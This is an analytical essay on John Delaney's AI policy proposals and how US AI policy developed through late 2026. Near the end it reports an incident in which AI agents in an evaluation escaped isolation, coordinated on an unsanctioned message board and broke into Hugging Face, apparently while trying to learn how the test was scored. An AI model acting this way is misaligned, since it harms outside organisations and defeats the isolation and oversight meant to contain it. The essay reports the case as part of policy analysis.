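Delaney wanted a "whole of government strategy" to win "the international AI race". He asked for five things:

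- resources to close gaps in ability between the United States and other high-tech countries
- more money for areas of research that needed it
- incentives for technical professionals to work for the government
- an immigration system that valued such professionals
- a crackdown on international theft of intellectual property

An interagency process would then prepare the country for AI under four headings: work, national security, privacy and programming bias.

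Under national security, Delaney wanted stronger AI defenses. He also wanted the United States to lead other countries in agreeing on rules of engagement, so that AI would not bring about "a lower threshold for violence". Presumably the concern is that leaders will use force more readily when machines rather than soldiers take the risks. Delaney did not say what the rules should contain or whether they should ban any weapon, but this heading did cover military AI, which his 2017 bill had not.

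The heading on bias is weaker. Delaney warned that people may trust AI to be impartial even when its programming repeats human prejudice, and that there may be "no clear ways to rectify it" afterwards. That goes too far, since developers can retrain a system on better data or stop using it, though they may struggle to find the bias in the first place. His bill had been more exact, because it covered how bias enters through the choice of training data. As a remedy, he proposed that the government develop best practices with companies and nonprofits, but he did not propose making them mandatory.

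Compared with the op-ed, the campaign page adds defense, immigration, government hiring and intellectual property. It drops the warning that a few companies might control AI, and it has no proposal on competition. It has no budget, deadlines or lead agency. Campaign pages often leave out such details, but Delaney had faulted Washington for having no plan, and a president would have had to settle them before carrying out this one.

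### What later governments did

On February 11, 2019, Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Initiative. The same day, Wired published the White House's op-ed *Why the U.S. Needs a Strategy for AI* (2019), less than nine months after Delaney had made the same case in the magazine. The order directed agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open up data and computing power, and train workers, with the Select Committee coordinating the work. It set deadlines but provided no new money. It also directed agencies to prefer American citizens for AI fellowships and training, which did not help with Delaney's request on immigration.

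GZERO Media's *The US Finally Has An Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Sort of)* called the order the closest Washington had come to a national strategy under Trump. But the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, had found in *How Congress can help ensure US leadership in artificial intelligence* (2019) that the US had no comprehensive strategy, and it was still asking for one that December in *The United States Needs a Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

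The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 included much of what Delaney's page lacked. It created a White House office and an interagency committee, required a strategic plan with regular updates, and authorized more than $6 billion for research over five years, though Congress has to provide the money separately. The act dealt mainly with research, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* later found that there was still no national strategy on AI policy.

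President Biden went further in October 2023 with an executive order that gave dozens of federal bodies tasks and deadlines. Trump revoked it in January 2025. That July his administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which lists more than 90 policy actions on innovation, infrastructure and international security. The plan names agencies for most of its actions but sets no budget.

| Delaney's request | Closest later federal step | Met? |
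|---|---|---|
| Interagency process | White House office and interagency committee (2020 act) | Yes |
| More research money | More than $6 billion authorized (2020 act) | Partly |
| Technical staff for government | Hiring drive in Biden's order, since revoked | Partly |
| Immigration of technical staff | Easier visas in Biden's order, since revoked | Only briefly |
| Action on intellectual property theft | Help for AI developers against hackers and insiders (2025 plan) | Partly |
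| Stronger AI defenses | Wider military use of AI (2025 plan) | Yes |
| International rules for military AI | Nonbinding declaration led by the United States (2023) | Partly |
| Best practices against bias | Voluntary NIST framework (2023) | Yes, but under revision |

Delaney's request to close gaps with other countries is too vague to test, because he did not name any gaps.

Immigration is the clearest failure. The Action Plan has no proposal to attract skilled foreigners, and in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire engineers from abroad.

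On bias, the government did almost exactly what Delaney had suggested. The 2020 act required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it developed with companies and civil society groups. The framework treats harmful bias as one of the risks developers should manage. In its Action Plan, the Trump administration then told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, and told agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias. The administration was worried about political slant rather than discrimination, which had been Delaney's concern.

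Delaney's main request was a national AI strategy, and the United States now has one in most senses of the term. It dates from 2023 at the earliest, or from 2025 if the 2023 order, since revoked, does not count. Delaney's direct influence on any of these plans was probably small, since think tanks and members of both parties were also asking for a national strategy.

### Congress in late 2026

Congress has not turned any of these plans into a comprehensive AI law. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 would write existing federal programs into law but also override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson in September to delay a recess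 until members had passed AI safeguards. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

In October Trump announced another interagency process, a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with vice chairs from the Defense Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Clayton promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Unlike the process described on Delaney's campaign page, the force has a named leader and a deadline.

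In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Rijo (2026) concluded in *Democrats win Congress* that the result had upended Republican plans to override state AI and privacy laws. McQue (2026) wrote in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* that AI rules will be a priority for the new majority, but that it can expect strong opposition from the White House.

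Democrats have not settled who will write those rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against such a panel to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, Delaney's home state, backed a joint committee of both chambers. On December 1 he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea.

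## Delaney's views on jobs, privacy and catastrophic risk

Delaney based his plans for AI on his expectation that it would do a great deal of good, and some harm that government could prevent. He worried less about harm to jobs than his campaign's publicity suggests. He was more troubled by the effects of technology on privacy and children, and he dismissed warnings that AI could end civilization.

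### Jobs and the example of globalization

Delaney expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. "Historically, innovation has always created more jobs than it's taken away," he told NPR in October 2017. That June he had told reporters that the idea of a future without jobs was "not well founded", according to The Hill.

He did not think this would protect everyone. At the same June briefing, he said globalization had been "net positive" but had hurt many people who the government should have known were at risk. He called the lack of help for them a "failure of public policy", Nextgov reported, and he wanted Congress not to repeat it with AI.

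The historical record supports him on both points. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), a study by the consulting firm McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, estimated that the personal computer had destroyed about 3.5 million American jobs since 1980 and created about 19.3 million. It also noted that average real wages in England stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution, even as productivity rose.

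In the past, displaced workers found new jobs partly because machines could not do those jobs. That may change if AI can learn a new job as fast as a person can. McKinsey raised a milder version of this concern, that automation might displace workers faster than before and in many industries at once.

Delaney's remedies assumed that there would be enough work and that people would need help to reach it. In the copy of his campaign's AI plan archived by Vote Smart, the proposals on work include:

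- better school curriculums, to give the country the technical talent that future jobs need
- universal education from pre-kindergarten through two years of community college or technical school
- more retraining, as part of a "social contract" with communities that AI harms
- portable benefits, which stay with a worker who changes employer, including health care
- incentives for companies to train their own staff

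Delaney had a personal reason to favor portable benefits. In Worth's 2019 interview, *Democratic Presidential Candidate John Delaney*, he said he had started his first business only because his wife's employer provided health care. He also wanted a certain share of government contractors to locate in struggling communities, because 80% of venture capital went to 50 of the country's 3,100 counties.

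Retraining is the most doubtful item. McKinsey found few precedents for retraining so many people in the middle of their careers. But its economic model shows why Delaney was right to want something like it. In that model, the United States was at or near full employment by 2030 no matter how quickly displaced workers found new jobs, but average wages were lower if some of them took years.

### Robot taxes, basic income and Andrew Yang

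Delaney did not commit to a robot tax, which would discourage companies from replacing workers with machines. In 2017 he said only that anyone who wanted the government to manage a lot of disruption would have to "find some revenues to pay for that". He thought it more realistic in the short term to subsidize wages in jobs that society needs but lack "a great economic model". He gave no examples, though care for the elderly would presumably qualify. His campaign's AI plan does not include the idea.

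In the Worth interview, Delaney called doubling the earned income tax credit "a better prescription" than a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The credit tops up the earnings of low-paid workers. Delaney estimated that doubling it would raise a typical payment from $3,000–$4,000 a year to $6,000–$8,000, and he would have paid for it by raising taxes on capital gains. He said the credit once had bipartisan support because people "had to work to get it".

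Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur also running for the Democratic nomination, had made basic income his main proposal. He wanted to pay Americans $1,000 a month, funded by a 10% value-added tax, according to Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018). Axios' *The AI-optimist for president* contrasted Delaney with Yang, who believed that automation was already causing social and economic decline. In Tech Brew's *Let's Hang With Andrew Yang, Pt. 2* (2019), Yang said the country was in the "third inning" of its greatest economic transformation, with retail, call center and food service jobs among those at risk.

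A tax credit for workers would not help someone who cannot find work, while Yang's payment would give that person $12,000 a year. Delaney's proposal is therefore better only if he was right that there would be enough jobs. In that case, it has the advantage of directing the money to people with low pay.

### The 54 million figure

Delaney's campaign made more alarming claims about jobs than he did. Its AI plan opened with a warning that, without an effective national strategy to prepare workers, "54 million workers could be displaced by 2030". The plan gave no source, but the number almost certainly comes from McKinsey's 2017 study, which estimated that between 16 million and 54 million American workers would have to leave their occupational category to find work by 2030. The campaign quoted the higher number, which is based on the fastest pace of automation in the study. The lower one is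 based on a middling pace.

The campaign's wording also changed what the number meant. "Displaced" suggests people who have lost their jobs, but the 54 million were people who would need to move from one of McKinsey's 58 broad categories of work to another, such as a factory worker who became a nursing assistant. McKinsey's estimate of job losses was higher, at up to 73 million American jobs, though economic growth and other forces could more than offset them, according to Transport Topics' *Automation Could Kill 73 Million US Jobs by 2030*.

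The campaign also implied that a national strategy could prevent the displacement. In McKinsey's scenarios, the number of people changing occupations depends largely on how quickly companies automate. Better training would help those 54 million people make the change, but it would not reduce their number much, and Delaney's partnerships between government and AI companies might have increased it by speeding up adoption. The campaign did write "could", but it left out McKinsey's caution that its intent was "not to forecast".

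Yang may have used the same estimate. Fifty-four million is about 32% of the 166 million workers McKinsey expected the country to have in 2030. Yang claimed during his campaign that technology would take the jobs of one in three American workers within 12 years, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), which is nearly the same share over nearly the same period. Delaney used his figure to argue for community college, while Yang used his to argue for a basic income.

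McKinsey's later estimates are inconclusive. In 2023 it predicted that the country might need 12 million more occupational changes by 2030, according to Lewis Silkin's *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (2023). That is well below 54 million, but it covers half as many years. A newer McKinsey study found that AI and robots could do about 40% of American jobs if companies redesigned their work, according to Workplace Insight's *AI and robotics could replace as many as 40 percent*. Robotics and Automation News reported that McKinsey again stressed this was "not a forecast of job losses".

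Delaney's 2018 book, *The Right Answer*, seems to add little about AI. Its last chapter is titled "Focus on the Future", according to Stauch's *By the book* (2019). The excerpts listed in OnTheIssues' *The Right Answer* cover a public-private training partnership and more money for research, but none has a heading about AI. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Right Answer* (2018), does not mention technology.

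### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US published a report relevant to Delaney's forecast. They estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its pre-pandemic trend, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

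Total employment therefore rose by about 3.7 million, which fits Delaney's view that AI would not end work. His theory also requires that innovation created the new jobs, which the increase does not show. The uneven results resemble his description of globalization, in which the country gained overall but particular groups lost.

The report does not establish that AI caused the losses and presents it only as a possible cause. The 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do little office work unaided, so something else probably started it, possibly higher interest rates.

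If AI is even part of the cause, the report's findings cast more doubt on Delaney's remedies than on his forecast. According to the report, the gap came from companies not hiring people rather than laying them off. Retraining and portable benefits mostly help people who already have a job or have just lost one. More schooling would reach young people looking for their first job, but Delaney wanted to guarantee only two years of it after high school, and many white-collar employers ask for a four-year degree.

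Delaney and others were preparing for a different problem. In 2017 McKinsey expected American demand for college graduates to grow and demand for people with less education to fall, although it also expected cuts in office support. Most of the jobs Yang named were in shops, restaurants and call centers. Delaney had faulted the government for failing to help people it should have known globalization would hurt, but it was much harder to know whom AI would hurt.

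### Privacy and children

In February 2018 Delaney told Axios that "we can handle the future of work question" but that he worried "much more about the situation with kids". He feared that technology was weakening children's ability to think freely and independently, and he said the greatest concern should be "having a free society". He has four daughters, and his wife was then the Washington director of Common Sense Media, which focuses on children's use of media.

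He explained the danger at a forum that June, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *The Dawn of a New Era* (2018). Phones could already recognize their owners' faces, and Delaney said they could also tell when someone smiled at a movie, responded to a parent's voice or disliked a color. Others could then use these reactions, he said, to send instant messages that influenced what the person bought or how they voted. He described this as something phones already did, but named no company that used them this way. He told Bloomberg Law that the same kind of AI could read children's emotions and manipulate the advertisements and political messages they saw.

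The campaign's AI plan turned this concern into a specific rule, one of its better proposals. Federal privacy standards would require companies to get people's consent before using a phone to monitor their facial expressions as they looked at content or advertisements.

Delaney's other main example was political advertising. He had to disclose that he had paid for an advertisement on television or radio, but he could run the same one online without saying so. He argued that Russia had used social media to interfere in the 2016 election because of this gap in the law, not because social media worked better. The gap was real and simple to close, but his explanation is doubtful, because much of the Russian effort consisted of ordinary posts from fake accounts, which a rule on paid advertising would not have covered.

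When an audience member at Brookings asked whether an advisory group on AI was still useful, Delaney said privacy no longer needed "advisory commissions". Six months earlier, he had introduced a bill to create an advisory committee that would have studied privacy. Now he wanted Congress to require disclosure for online political advertising, give consumers more control of their data and update telecommunications law. He still thought commissions could help with robotics and the future of work. The distinction is reasonable if, as he believed, the harm to privacy had already begun and most of the disruption to jobs was still to come.

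The moderator, Nicol Turner-Lee, asked the panel whether government should start with bias, citing bail and sentencing algorithms that she said kept African Americans in jail longer. Delaney replied with "three words, privacy, transparency, disclosure". He wanted people to know how developers had programmed a system, as far as intellectual property allowed, and what was really happening to them when they used it. This did not answer her question, because a defendant could know how a biased algorithm had scored her and still go to jail.

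Julia Powles, a research fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute, had argued earlier on the same panel that people who treat AI systems as inevitable can only try to make them "a little bit more computationally fair", when perhaps "the inevitability is unfair itself". Developers can correct a facial recognition system that fails to recognize some minorities, but the result may be surveillance that covers everyone. Powles thought the right decision in some cases was not to use the system.

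Powles's objection also applies to Delaney's formula, because a company would be disclosing a system it had already decided to use. She also thought privacy laws placed too much weight on individuals, when privacy was more of a collective value. That is a problem for Delaney's rule on facial expressions, since many people agree to any request in an app.

Delaney partly answered this by retelling a Warren Buffett story about a driverless car that must hit either an oncoming car carrying a driver and two passengers or a girl on a bicycle. Delaney said the public would want to know who had programmed that choice and would "freeze everything" until it found out. Transparency can therefore help people reject a technology as well as accept it. But in his account people reject the system after it is in use, whereas Powles wanted companies to have to meet conditions beforehand, as they do with food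 and drugs.

At Brookings, Delaney called protecting citizens and consumers the "most important component" of a national AI strategy. Powles found his outline compelling but warned that governments often let such protections fall away when they pursue innovation. In his campaign's plan, privacy came third, after work and national security. He still pressed for a privacy law, asking Congress or the states in April 2019 to pass one, particularly for data from self-driving cars, according to Miller (2019), in *Ex-Rep. John Delaney, in presidential bid, links privacy legislation*.

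### Warnings of catastrophe

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said in July 2017 that AI was a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". That October, NPR asked about Musk's warnings, and Pete Olson, the AI Caucus's other chair, answered that an AI takeover "won't happen". Delaney was more careful, saying he could imagine AI-powered drones killing 10,000 people in 30 seconds but expected "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" before that. People could intervene through programming, transparency, and rules that government and industry wrote together.

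Delaney was blunter at Brookings, where he called "doomsayers" such as Musk dangerous to the discussion and said they had "no ability to predict" the end of the world. He said Musk's success with electric cars gave him no special insight into AI.

This is a fair point about Musk, but it applies equally to Delaney, who predicted moments later that AI would be good for humanity because innovation generally had been. If nobody can foresee the outcome, that is a reason to study the worst possibilities, and his own bill had not included this among its committee's tasks.

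Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, took a better position on the same panel, and one that Delaney could have accepted while remaining an optimist. Miailhe called preparing for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "an act of conviction, not an act of science", but he did not think it was too early to start. He argued that learning to govern today's algorithms would lay the foundation for solving the larger problem.

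His argument about intervention is stronger, but it depends on people noticing a danger, being able to stop it and choosing to do so. An incident in July 2026 tested this. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

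Keeping the agents isolated was the kind of human intervention Delaney had in mind, but it failed, and nobody stopped the agents before they broke into another organization's systems. The incident also shows that a great many agents can go wrong together, which leaves people less time to react than "a thousand opportunities" suggests.

It is much weaker evidence for Musk's prediction. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, and nothing in that finding suggests that they wanted to harm people or take power. They were also taking a test of hacking ability, so an attack was less surprising than it would have been from agents doing office work. People discovered the attack and investigated it, as Delaney would have expected.

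OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The response has been mixed. California sued the company in November, but in September Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Delaney's argument depends on people acting when they have the opportunity, and Congress has so far missed at least one opportunity.

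Delaney had hoped that education would give lawmakers a "balanced perspective" and keep fear out of AI policy. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, the discussion "took a turn toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. Several of the members' worries were more practical, such as federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. One Republican feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force, nearly the opposite of the killer drones Delaney had imagined.

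Delaney has made no known public statements on AI since his presidential campaign, so it is unclear whether any of this has changed his mind.
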